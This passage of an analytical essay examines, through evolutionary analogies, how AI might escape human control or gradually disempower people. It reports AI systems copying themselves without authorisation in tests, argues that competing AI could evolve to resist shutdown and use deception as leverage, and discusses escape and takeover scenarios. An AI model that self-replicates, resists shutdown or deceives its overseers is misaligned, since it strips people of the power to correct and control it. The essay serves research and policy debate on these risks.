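Lo and Zhao compare three ways of reducing this loss. In Darwinian evolution, behaviour stays fixed within each line, and the better-adapted lines become more common. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution is the slowest. For easy problems, the benefit of testing *n* variants can grow roughly as 2 ln *n*, so testing 100 variants instead of 10 about doubles the benefit.

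Suppose the test is wrong and rewards *f* = 0.5 when the best value is 0.8. An agent that directs its own evolution will settle on 0.5, and the loss of 0.19 will remain. Testing more variants only gets it there sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. In the model, natural selection acting on real outcomes can correct the mistake, though perhaps slowly.

That correction would not necessarily help people, because natural selection in the model favours the fastest-growing AI, which may not be the one that serves people best. The result also shows that Boudry and Friederich's distinction between blind and intelligent selection leaves out the important case of a selector that has foresight but uses a bad test.

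### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry set out his objections in *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published *Evolvable AI*. He agrees that uncontrolled AI evolution would be very dangerous but calls the paper's view of how close it is "overstated". *Evolvable AI* had asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". In his longer essay, Boudry replies that the COVID-19 virus came from a line that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has been under human control throughout its history.

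In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, because they cannot fully understand its workings, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Tests can miss these failures even if people keep complete control of AI's reproduction.

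Some AI systems have copied themselves in tests, sometimes without authorisation. Müller and colleagues grant that this ability did not come from evolution, but say it could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario. They also explain that their comparison with Wuhan was about prevention. In their view, scientists already knew the routes by which a new animal virus could reach people, and stricter rules could have limited them.

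Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, finds this puzzling, since he doubts anyone could have listed every such route before 2020. He also objects that the precautionary principle covers the risks of using a technology but not the risks of doing without it. His example is opposition to nuclear power, which led people to burn more fossil fuel and caused tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. But he accepts that a principle limited to true catastrophes might be reasonable.

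The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think that an AI's ability to deceive could give it leverage over people, whether the ability evolved or emerged in training. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate text by people who deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings may live to reproduce because it fools a bird. In Boudry's view, a language model does not benefit in this way, because its future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

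This does not fit well with his earlier essay, where he says that deception seems to harm a model's chances because AI companies retrain models that show it. If so, a model's future does depend partly on whether anyone notices its deception. A model whose deception went undetected would have an advantage over one whose deception was detected, even if neither had any goals. Boudry makes a stronger point when he says that a Darwinian explanation would need to show this happening over many generations. Neither side cites evidence of such a trend.

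### What does each side concede?

Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks less than their papers' titles suggest. All three agree that AI would probably evolve to resist being switched off if systems competed and reproduced freely for many generations. Boudry goes further in his essays. He thinks self-copying AI will probably escape at some point, by accident or through malice, and would then be very hard to eradicate. He supports a ban on releasing it. He also agrees that breeders of AI may increasingly have to work without understanding what they breed.

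He does not expect the escape to be catastrophic. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without either side winning, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite benefits from sparing its host only as long as it needs one. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give the less comforting example of cyanobacteria, whose oxygen made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier microbes. Cyanobacteria did not depend on those microbes, so losing them did cyanobacteria no harm.

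Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that catastrophe is less likely in the breeder scenario. According to The Brighter Side, they acknowledge that self-improving AI systems mostly remain in closed test environments and that AI still relies on people to maintain it. They also accept that limits on deployment hold back open-ended evolution. In their reply, they say that evolvable AI may only be beginning. On Boudry's reading, they do not claim, as Hendrycks does, that AI is already undergoing the dangerous kind of Darwinian evolution.

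Hendrycks makes a concession too, noting that technologies such as aviation have become safer in competitive markets.

Evidence from biology doesn't settle how easily a domesticated lineage can escape. *Getting Back to Nature* reports that domestication often makes animals and plants less able to survive in the wild, yet many have gone feral.

It is also too early to call AI a major transition. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) accepts that some trends in AI resemble earlier transitions, such as growing complexity and teams of agents that work as a unit, but notes that similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. It says that an entirely new form of intelligent life would qualify, and that a lasting union of people and machines might too.

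### How would anyone know that AI had gone feral?

Calling one system domesticated and another feral is of little use to a regulator without a way to tell them apart. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check each system for five properties:

1. It can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or other parts persist and pass to later versions.
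3. It has some means of producing variants, such as rewriting its own code.
4. Something favours some variants over others, such as test scores, popularity or success at avoiding detection.
5. It can act on the outside world, for instance through a web browser or rented computers.

Many current agents already have several of these. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory as it works. An agent that does this is learning, but it becomes part of an evolving population only if its revisions pass to other agents and affect how many copies there are.

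They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing where each prompt, memory and set of weights came from. They would also prohibit some actions, such as an agent acquiring computing power or deploying itself without supervision. Developers would have to test in advance that they could shut a system down.

Lineage records would help answer the scientific question as well as the regulatory one. With enough of them, researchers could see whether certain traits were spreading even though nobody had selected for them. Subliminal learning complicates this because a record might show which model taught which, but not what the student inherited. Rana and Singh also don't give numbers for their thresholds, such as how much unsupervised copying would be too much.

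### How much do people still steer?

People still decide which leading models to train and release, but AI does a growing share of the work. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which may be biased.

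Google DeepMind reported more human involvement, but its figure is not directly comparable because it measures whether a person took any part in a code change, rather than who led the research. According to the news site Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company said in October that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI nevertheless wrote most of the code that went into use.

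Neither figure measures who controls reproduction, which is the usual test of domestication. A farmer can leave feeding and milking to machines and still choose which bull to breed from. Likewise, Claude could lead most of Anthropic's research while people decided which model to release. Conversely, people could write every line of code and still feel forced by competition to release whatever performed best, as Hendrycks fears.

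On present evidence, people mostly direct AI's evolution as an information carrier, and the clearest exceptions are limited to small simulations. But the share of research that Claude led rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months. If AI systems come to design candidate models, test them and recommend the best one, a person may still approve each new model but have little basis for refusing it.

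## What keeps humans influential if culture no longer needs human minds?

People could lose influence even while they still choose which AI systems to copy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without people. If AI does the same work more cheaply, that reason no longer holds.

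### Why it matters that institutions need people

In this account, people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also because institutions depend on them. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed, even if its leaders care little about them. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence that comes from dependence may be the more important kind, and that people overlook it because every society has had it.

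Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. They do so because people steer them deliberately and because they depend on human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little if the employer can run more copies of a program.
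4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive products. AI may pursue the same rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so people who lose influence over one find it harder to defend their influence over the rest.
6. If people lose influence over all of them, they may be unable to command resources or change outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

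Competition drives the third step, as it does in Hendrycks's argument, because firms and states that keep people in charge may fall behind rivals that don't. In the United States, labour has received around 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, workers would earn and spend less, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

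Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would protect people from poverty, but it illustrates the fifth step, because people would come to depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. The comparison suggests a tendency with exceptions such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and is still one. But Norway also still taxes wages and needs its workers.

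Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more for the same resources.

### When an idea harms the people who hold it

Human minds are the older information carrier in culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, practices and beliefs as variants that compete to spread. Until now, all of these variants have needed human hosts, which limited the harm they could do. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them.

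The Xhosa cattle killing shows how this limit works. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was spreading at the time, which made the prophecy easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle and about 40,000 people starved, after which the prophecy lost its following.

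The Xhosa survived, and today they number more than nine million. The belief ended without killing everyone who held it, presumably because the ancestors did not return and survivors could see the harm it had done. A harmful idea can fail because it kills the people who would have spread it, or because others see the harm and reject the idea. AI could remove the first check. The second would still work, but poorly if the harm is slow or hard to connect with the idea.

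Diseases follow a similar pattern. A virus that kills people very quickly spreads badly from person to person, but it can keep infecting people if it lives mainly in another species. A small model shows the same thing for beliefs. Suppose *B* people hold a harmful belief. Each persuades β others a year, a share μ lose interest, and the belief kills or ruins a share *v*. AI systems persuade a further *a* people a year. The number of believers then changes each year by

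(β − μ − *v*)*B* + *a*

Without AI, *a* is zero and the belief spreads only if *v* is less than β − μ. If β is 0.5 and μ is 0.2, a belief that ruins more than 30 per cent of its holders each year dies out. But if AI systems persuade 1,000 people a year to adopt a belief that ruins 80 per cent of its holders annually, the number of believers settles at *a*/(μ + *v* − β), or 2,000, and the belief ruins 1,600 people every year. The norm for small families discussed earlier would eventually run short of people to pass it on, but human losses do not affect the AI systems that spread this belief.

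The model assumes that nobody corrects the AI systems. It also shows only that a very harmful belief could persist, and gives no reason to expect one. Most of the world's ideas do not need Xhosa minds to spread, yet they have not evolved to destroy the Xhosa. An idea that spreads among machines might have no effect on people.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a reason to expect some harm. Once AI systems create and pass on much of culture, the ideas that spread will tend to be ones that AI systems can easily understand, can easily transmit or benefit from. An idea that persuades people to pay for AI to spread it further would have an advantage over one that does not. This would favour ideas that exploit people over ideas that kill them, at least while people have something worth taking.

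Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, and their accounts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. But people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney interesting. AI companies also now usually modify their products to prevent such behaviour.

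### How much text does AI write?

Three papers estimate how much of the web's text AI writes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) both use samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers newly published sites, using the earliest copies of pages in the Internet Archive.

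| Study | Sample | What counted as AI text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019 to August 2026 | Text that AI wrote or edited, after correction for detector errors | 24% of all pages in August 2026, and 33% of those only in English |
| Bestvater and colleagues | About 490,000 pages in English, 2021 to July 2026 | Pages a detector flagged, without correction | 10% of pages in July 2026, and over a third of dated pages published since ChatGPT's release |
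| Dolezal and colleagues | Pages in English from 33 months, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pages a detector flagged as AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% of new sites by mid-2025 |

The first two results for English differ by a factor of three, although both teams used the same archive and the same main detector. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. If a detector catches a share *t* of AI pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, the true share of AI pages is

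*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Bestvater's team found that the detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT. In Visokay's tests it caught about 72.5 per cent of text written entirely by AI. Correcting for both rates would raise an estimate of 10 per cent only to about 12.6 per cent (0.09/0.715), so most of the gap must have another cause. The teams probably set the detector differently, and Visokay and colleagues also left out very short pages and counted text that AI had only edited.

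The figures for new pages agree more closely, but both have weaknesses. The Pew Research Center, where Bestvater's team works, notes that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date and that these are not a random sample. All three groups also used versions of one detector, Pangram, so they may share some errors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with the rival detector GPTZero. Of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written, GPTZero labelled 108 as human-written.

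The upward trend is clearer than the exact level. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. AI text is unevenly distributed, appearing on 27.5 per cent of pages on the sites with the fewest important links, which include many small businesses, but on 11.6 per cent of pages on the most central sites. AI text's share of what people read may therefore differ a good deal from its share of pages.

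People can keep control even as AI writes more text. A roofer who asks a chatbot to describe the firm's services, for example, still decides what to advertise. But AI also affects what people read. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that 60 per cent of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they read the AI summaries above search results. Someone who reads only the summary relies on an AI to select what matters in other people's writing.

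AI text also differs from human text in content. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages resembled one another in meaning about a third more than human pages did, and scored roughly twice as high for positive sentiment. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more factual errors, contrary to what many people suspect. Because the study compared monthly averages, other changes on the web could have affected the trends.

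### Do people pick up AI's habits?

Writing is poor evidence of whether AI changes how people express themselves. Bestvater and colleagues found that long dashes became about twice as common on newly published pages between early 2023 and early 2026, but AI wrote many of those pages. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, avoided this problem by studying unscripted speech. They have since extended their data to April 2026.

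The researchers first had language models edit human texts to find out which words the models favoured. Then they transcribed 737,083 hours of podcasts and filtered out scripted speech. For each favoured word, they built a synthetic control by combining other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. They used it to estimate how often people would have said the word if ChatGPT had never appeared.

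"Delve" was the clearest case. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, it appeared in about 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than expected. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. In sports podcasts, "delve" became slightly less common.

The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

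People can therefore learn from AI without realising it. But the experiment lasted only one session, and adopting an AI's words is very different from adopting its values. People also pick up words from one another to a similar degree. The podcasts were all in English and included only people who choose to speak in public.

The later history of "delve" suggests people keep some control. Once the word became known as a sign of AI writing, speakers began to avoid it, and by the last months of the data its use in science and technology podcasts had fallen 15 per cent below the expected level. OpenAI's later models also used it less. Other words that AI favours, such as "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed common. People seem able to reject an AI habit once they notice it, just as the Xhosa prophecy's followers came to reject it.

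### What do AI agents pass to one another?

The largest natural experiment in machine-to-machine culture is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.1 million posts by about 179,000 agents over 100 days. It represented each post's meaning numerically and measured how similar the posts in each of 42 forums became.

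Posts grew significantly more alike in 12 forums and less alike in 8. The forums' vocabularies also diverged, by about a third on a standard measure of difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the forums became distinct through sorting, without the agents learning from one another. Agents that stayed for a long time did not change how they wrote. Newcomers already resembled the forum they joined, and agents that fitted in remained active longer.

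*MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents over one month, found more social influence. Agents adopted their communities' norms and objected when others broke them. After a popular post, they posted more and drifted further from the personas their instructions described. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. An agent might learn to follow a forum's customs without changing its vocabulary.

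Neither study shows a culture that could continue without people. The agents' behaviour came mostly from their prompts and the current discussion, and Li and colleagues say they did not appear to have long-term memories of their own. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers Moltbook's first eight months, mentions continuing disputes about how many people take part. If AI companies withdrew their models, no agents would be left to respond to the remaining posts.

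### How companies could hand over control

Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures on society as a whole. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, finds a similar process inside AI companies. The argument builds on instrumental convergence, the older idea that an AI with almost any fixed goal would have reasons to protect itself, gather resources and improve its abilities, because these would help it reach that goal. Estep points out that this idea does not apply directly to today's language models, because they mostly pursue whatever goal a user brings.

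AI companies already act on their models' behalf by guarding them against theft and copying, buying them more computing power and making them more capable. Ordinary commercial motives are enough to explain this. Estep predicts that the models will take over this work as companies delegate more of it, until people may no longer control it at all. Estep compares this to a driver who trains a self-driving car by example and gradually does less, until the steering wheel no longer does anything.

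Estep's main evidence is that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers now mostly direct and review that work. This figure, like Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads, is evidence of who does the work more than of who controls it, unless reviewers can no longer understand what they approve. Estep does not say at what point control has passed to the AI, so the prediction is hard to test.

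Estep recommends that people protect themselves by merging with AI, and regards language models as an early stage of the merger because they learn from human writing. A merger could preserve much of the information in human culture without necessarily preserving anyone's influence, just as the survival of mitochondrial genes in the nucleus did not give mitochondria control of the cell.

### Could ownership, votes or loyal AI protect people?

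In August 2025, the podcast host Rob Wiblin raised the objection with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, that if people own the AI systems, the profits will flow to them even when nobody works. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Similarly, kings who once had absolute power became figureheads.

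These examples show that ownership at the start of an economic change does not guarantee power at the end. They are weaker evidence that owners end up destitute, and Duvenaud conceded that people might keep a small share of the income forever. That share could still leave them with little influence. Suppose people own everything at first, their wealth grows by 15 per cent a year, and the economy grows by 20 per cent. After 30 years they will be about 66 times richer, but their share will have fallen to (1.15/1.20)³⁰, or about 28 per cent.

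The calculation works only if something other than people can own the rest. If the law lets only people own companies, and courts enforce it, people's share stays at 100 per cent. So the objection is strong as long as legal ownership brings real control. Estep's reviewers may not understand the work they approve, which is a reason to doubt that ownership will always bring control.

Voters could also remove a government that failed to protect them, but Duvenaud expects every party to promise human control and then find that competition with other countries prevents it. He adds that governments tolerate protest partly because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing but free time, a government might restrict their freedom to protect itself.

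Critics answer that if a government suppresses protest or cancels elections, the decisive event is a seizure of power, which people have worried about for a long time. This is a fair criticism of some of the scenarios, but it doesn't cover cases where elections continue and voters choose badly because AI has shaped what they want, much as most believers in Nongqawuse's prophecy would presumably have voted to kill the cattle.

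The same disagreement arises over purchasing power. People have strong instincts to stay alive, and as long as they are the main customers for books, films and AI companions, they can reject ideas that plainly threaten them. But culture also affects what people want to buy. Wealthy people can still adopt strange beliefs, and their money sometimes helps them spread them.

Others find the theory too abstract. Its defenders have offered concrete possibilities, such as people leaving their wealth to AI systems they have come to see as humanity's rightful successors. These examples illustrate the theory but don't show how likely it is. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to measure the problem, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the share of widely read material that it creates. The studies of web pages begin to measure the second, but they count what AI writes,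 not what people read.

A last defence is to give everyone a loyal AI adviser, which could warn them about manipulation and bargain for them. Kulveit and colleagues propose such advisers but doubt that loyalty to individuals is enough. A company's loyal AI could help it replace workers, even if those workers had equally loyal AIs of their own. Loyal advisers would help most if they allowed people to make and enforce agreements that would hurt anyone who kept to them while others did not. Otherwise each person might get good advice on how to compete and still lose influence along with everyone else.

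### Do the conditions for survival hold for people?

The older information carriers that survived in biology usually did work the newer carrier could not. Some were also copied along with the newer carrier, had many other parts depending on them, or had their own niche. These conditions come from only a few cases, but they help show which human advantages are secure and which ones AI could weaken.

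AI still needs people to build its data centres, generate its electricity and pay for its services. It may also need their writing, because models trained repeatedly on other models' output can deteriorate, a problem called model collapse. But Yakura and colleagues warn that AI now influences human speech, and Dolezal and colleagues note that the later stages of training rely mostly on newly generated data.

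AI could weaken this condition more than any other, because its developers are trying to make it do all kinds of human work. The condition could also fail for most people long before it failed for everyone. An economy might need a few hundred thousand technicians and little labour from anyone else. The technicians could still threaten to stop work, but the rest of the population would have lost that power.

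People and AI reproduce separately, so a model can spread whether or not its users have children. Money currently links them, because a model spreads widely only if someone pays to run it, and the money comes mostly from people or from firms that sell to people. That gives AI companies a reason to keep their customers satisfied and solvent. The link would weaken if AI-run firms came to trade mainly with one another.

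People are also hard to remove from institutions. Laws require human judges, directors and ministers, and thousands of other rules depend on a person to sign, testify or take the blame. Changing all these rules at once would be nearly impossible, but an institution can hand tasks to AI one at a time, much as mitochondria lost genes to the nucleus. The law may then protect the office more than the power that went with it, as in Britain, where the monarchy would be difficult to abolish but the monarch decides very little.

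The last condition is that humans keep a niche. People will probably go on wanting some things from other people, such as friendship, live sport and perhaps religious leadership, even if machines can imitate these. Humans can also survive without AI, as they did until recently. This puts them in a much stronger position than mitochondria, which cannot live outside their cells, but humans would lose some of that advantage if they forgot how to run farms and power stations without AI.

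A niche can be lively and still have little effect on the world around it. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which now produce more art and reach more people than before but remain marginal in the states that surround them. A niche also takes up space that others may want. Duvenaud imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land while the machine economy keeps doubling, until others begin to ask why so few people should have so much land and sunlight. If machines could make far more valuable use of that acre, the family would keep it only as long as the law protected them and they had enough influence to keep the law from changing.

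## Where does the comparison between carriers and people fail?

In the biological cases, the older carrier was a molecule or a genome, and its fate depended only on whether something kept copying it. People also care about how they live and who makes the decisions. Their lives could get worse and they could lose control over decisions while their genes and culture kept multiplying.

### Genomes, minds and people with interests

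The "older carrier" could mean the human genome, the human mind as a bearer of culture, or people with interests of their own, and the choice matters because what is good for one can be bad for another.

In 1951, doctors in Baltimore took cells from the tumour of a patient named Henrietta Lacks without asking her. She died that year. Laboratories around the world still grow descendants of those cells, so a version of her genome has outlived her by 75 years, but she did not benefit from its survival. Chickens also show that a genome can spread without benefiting the individuals who carry it. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, and most of them live for a few weeks in crowded sheds.

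Culture can also outlast the people who made it. Sumerian died out as a mother tongue around 2000 BC, but scribes who spoke other languages went on copying Sumerian texts for about two thousand years. Machines trained on human writing could likewise go on copying English texts after humans died out.

People can also gain when a carrier loses. Contraception reduces the number of copies of human genes, but many people value it because it lets them decide how many children to have.

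| Possible future | Do human genomes persist? | Does human culture persist? | Do people decide? | Do people live well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines keep frozen human cells after people die out | Yes | Perhaps | No | Nobody is left |
| Machines carry on human culture after people die out | No | Yes | No | Nobody is left |
| A benevolent AI rules over people | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps very well |
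| A few people live in poverty on land that machines don't want | Yes | In part | Only on local matters | No |
| People move their minds into computers | No | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Some people who build AI expect a benevolent AI to rule. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who thought superintelligence would permanently disempower humanity. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. If he is right, two information carriers, the human genome and the human mind, would survive in a world where people decided nothing important.

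The biological cases are therefore evidence only about whether genomes and culture persist. RNA has no interests, so its survival in the ribosome is neither good nor bad for it. Estimates of elimination risk based on past cases don't show whether surviving people would have power or live well. The subordination of a carrier is also not always bad for people. For example, parents who choose among embryos bring human genes further under the control of culture, and they do it because they expect it to benefit their children.

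### What difference does foresight make?

People can foresee a loss of influence and pass laws to prevent it, which RNA could not do when DNA emerged. This makes disempowerment less likely. In one precedent, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every UN member eventually joined the agreement.

People can also bargain. In *Pan-Evo*, the biologist William Sherwin (2024) suggests that humans and AI could end up living apart because people and the machines that run AI are suited to very different environments. He compares this to one species splitting into two, and thinks it need not be particularly hostile if people learn to judge information and cooperate better. If people and AI wanted different places, neither would give up much by agreeing to separate. But data centres currently compete with homes for land and electricity.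 An agreement also lasts only while each side can hold the other to it, so people would have to secure it while AI still needed them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which software learns from rewards), doubts that humanity can act as one. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, he said that no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and that people do not agree on how to run the world.

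The more developers there are, the less likely they are to all obey a ban on some dangerous kind of AI. Suppose *n* developers decide independently, and each obeys with probability *q*. The chance that all of them obey is *q*ⁿ. If *q* is 0.95, that is about 60 per cent for ten developers and 8 per cent for fifty.

A treaty with inspections would improve these odds, because the developers' choices would no longer be independent. Like the ozone agreement, it would not need a world government. But ozone was an easier case, since manufacturers could switch to other chemicals at a tolerable cost, while a country that gave up advanced AI might fall behind its rivals. Sutton's point is a good reason to expect agreements to be difficult, but not to conclude that they are impossible.

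Foresight also helps only if people still want to prevent the outcome. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* predicts that disempowerment "will probably feel fine", because people will develop a culture that explains why giving the future to AI is right. This prediction is hard to test, since people could feel fine because they had been manipulated or because things had turned out well. A better test of disempowerment would be whether people could still reverse the arrangement if they changed their minds.

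Even people who dislike what they foresee may do nothing about it. Teslo's acquaintance expected humanity to lose control and worked at a company that was helping to bring this about. He believed nobody could stop superintelligence. If enough of the people who could slow development believe this, their belief can help make it true.

### Is a faster transition more dangerous?

Nobody knows how long DNA took to replace RNA as the molecule that stores cells' genes. Even lactase persistence took more than 3,000 years to become common in Europe. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI-written text went from almost nothing to about a quarter of web pages in under four years.

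Speed matters in relation to how fast people can respond. Suppose AI makes 2 per cent of the important decisions in an economy, its share doubles every *T* years, and a government takes *D* years to pass a law. By the time the law takes effect, the share will have grown by a factor of

2^(*D*/*T*)

If *D* is 4 and *T* is 1, the factor is 16, so AI will be making 32 per cent of the decisions by the time the law arrives. If *T* is 1,000, AI's share will hardly have changed by then. In this respect, the speed of AI makes disempowerment more likely than the older cases suggest.

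People notice fast changes more easily than slow ones. If a country handed its power stations to AI over ten years, many engineers who remembered how to run them would still be alive at the end, but none would be if the handover took a century. The kind of dependence that kept Ma and colleagues' simulated cells from returning to RNA may also take time to build up.

A transition can also fail because it is too fast, as it did for the simulated cells that switched to DNA too quickly. An economy that dismissed its technicians before machines could repair themselves might break down similarly. People would then regain some influence, but they could starve if the same machines had been producing their food.

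AI might speed up the response as well, for instance by helping officials draft rules and check whether companies follow them. This would reduce *D* but also make governments more dependent on AI.

### Does it help that people design AI?

Nobody designed DNA, but people design AI and train it largely on human culture, so they have a chance to give it goals they approve of. All else being equal, this makes disempowerment less likely.

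Sutton thinks design changes the nature of the transition. He told Patel that the universe is moving from an age of replicators to an "age of design". He said people can replicate something without really understanding it, as parents do when they have children, but they understand how a designed thing works and so can change it in different ways and at different speeds. He suggests that future AIs may not be replicated at all, because AIs will design other AIs.

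Today's language models are closer to replicated things than to designed ones by Sutton's definition, because companies can copy them perfectly but do not fully understand how they work. Patel raised a similar worry about great power passing very quickly to "entities we don't fully understand". Design therefore offers reassurance mostly about a future kind of AI. The designers of that AI may also be machines, so people could lose influence without any Darwinian evolution.

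An AI that starts with goals its makers approve of might not keep them, either. Sutton imagines an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn about different subjects and then absorbs what they bring back. He warns that this information could contain viruses or hidden goals, and that an AI could lose its mind by taking it in.

Training AI on human culture may make it friendly to humans, but it also helps AI replace them. DNA inherited its first genes from RNA, and this made the RNA genome dispensable rather than protecting it. Similarly, an AI trained on millions of doctors' notes is better able to replace doctors than one without that training. Human training data could give AI human values, or at least a good understanding of them, but a firm can still use a well-behaved AI to replace its staff.

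Future AI may also learn less from human culture. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton argues that today's AI learns from human data but future AI will learn from experience. He expects experience to be much more powerful because it can keep providing new knowledge. Sutton and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

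In the Patel interview, Sutton gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, was trained on games between human Go players. AlphaZero learned without human games and was stronger, but people still chose its goal of winning at Go. An AI that learns everything from experience also needs a measure of which experiences are good, so its makers still have an opportunity to shape its goals. However, they would lose the accidental benefit of training on human writing, which contains a great deal about what people value and why.

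Oak Lab's target is a mind with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that runs on 20 watts. It would use about 175 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, costing around $26 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nobody has built such a machine, and the hardware would add to the cost. But if one could do most office work, hardly anyone could compete with it on wages, whatever the machine's values were.

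### Replacement in one step

Evolution has no way of shutting down an organism for rebuilding. Each intermediate version has to live and reproduce. Suppose a new arrangement needs three particular mutations, each with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per copy, and harms the organism until all three are present. The chance that a single copy acquires them all at once is

(10⁻⁸)³ = 10⁻²⁴

If each mutation were useful by itself, selection could spread them one at a time, and no step would require an event with a probability below 10⁻⁸. Deeply entrenched parts, such as ribosomal RNA, have lasted so long partly because changing them takes several mutations that are useful only together.

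Engineers can plan all three changes and make them together. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Every driver, junction and road sign depended on the old rule, and the change could not be gradual because mixing the two rules would have caused many crashes. The government made the switch overnight after about four years of preparation, although 83 per cent of voters had rejected the idea in a 1955 referendum.

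Entrenchment protects people less than it protected ribosomal RNA, which makes disempowerment more likely. A company could build and test an entire automated department before dismissing anyone. It could also replace one AI with another of a different design, as Google DeepMind did when it moved from AlphaGo to AlphaZero.

The difference is smaller than it looks, though. Sweden knew which signs and junctions it had to change, but nobody has a complete list of what hospital staff do, because nurses notice things that appear in no job description. A hospital that replaced its staff all at once would find out what it had missed only when patients were harmed, so it would probably try the new system on one ward first, which is a workable intermediate. A sudden replacement also gives people something definite to oppose. Replacement in one step is another way people could lose influence, but they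 could also lose it gradually.

### Is it enough if intelligence persists?

Some people see no tragedy in machines displacing humans, because they think what counts is that information or intelligence carries on. Moravec took this view of his robot descendants, and Sutton is now one of its best-known defenders. In the Patel interview he gives four reasons for expecting succession:

1. No government or organisation can act for humanity as a whole.
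2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
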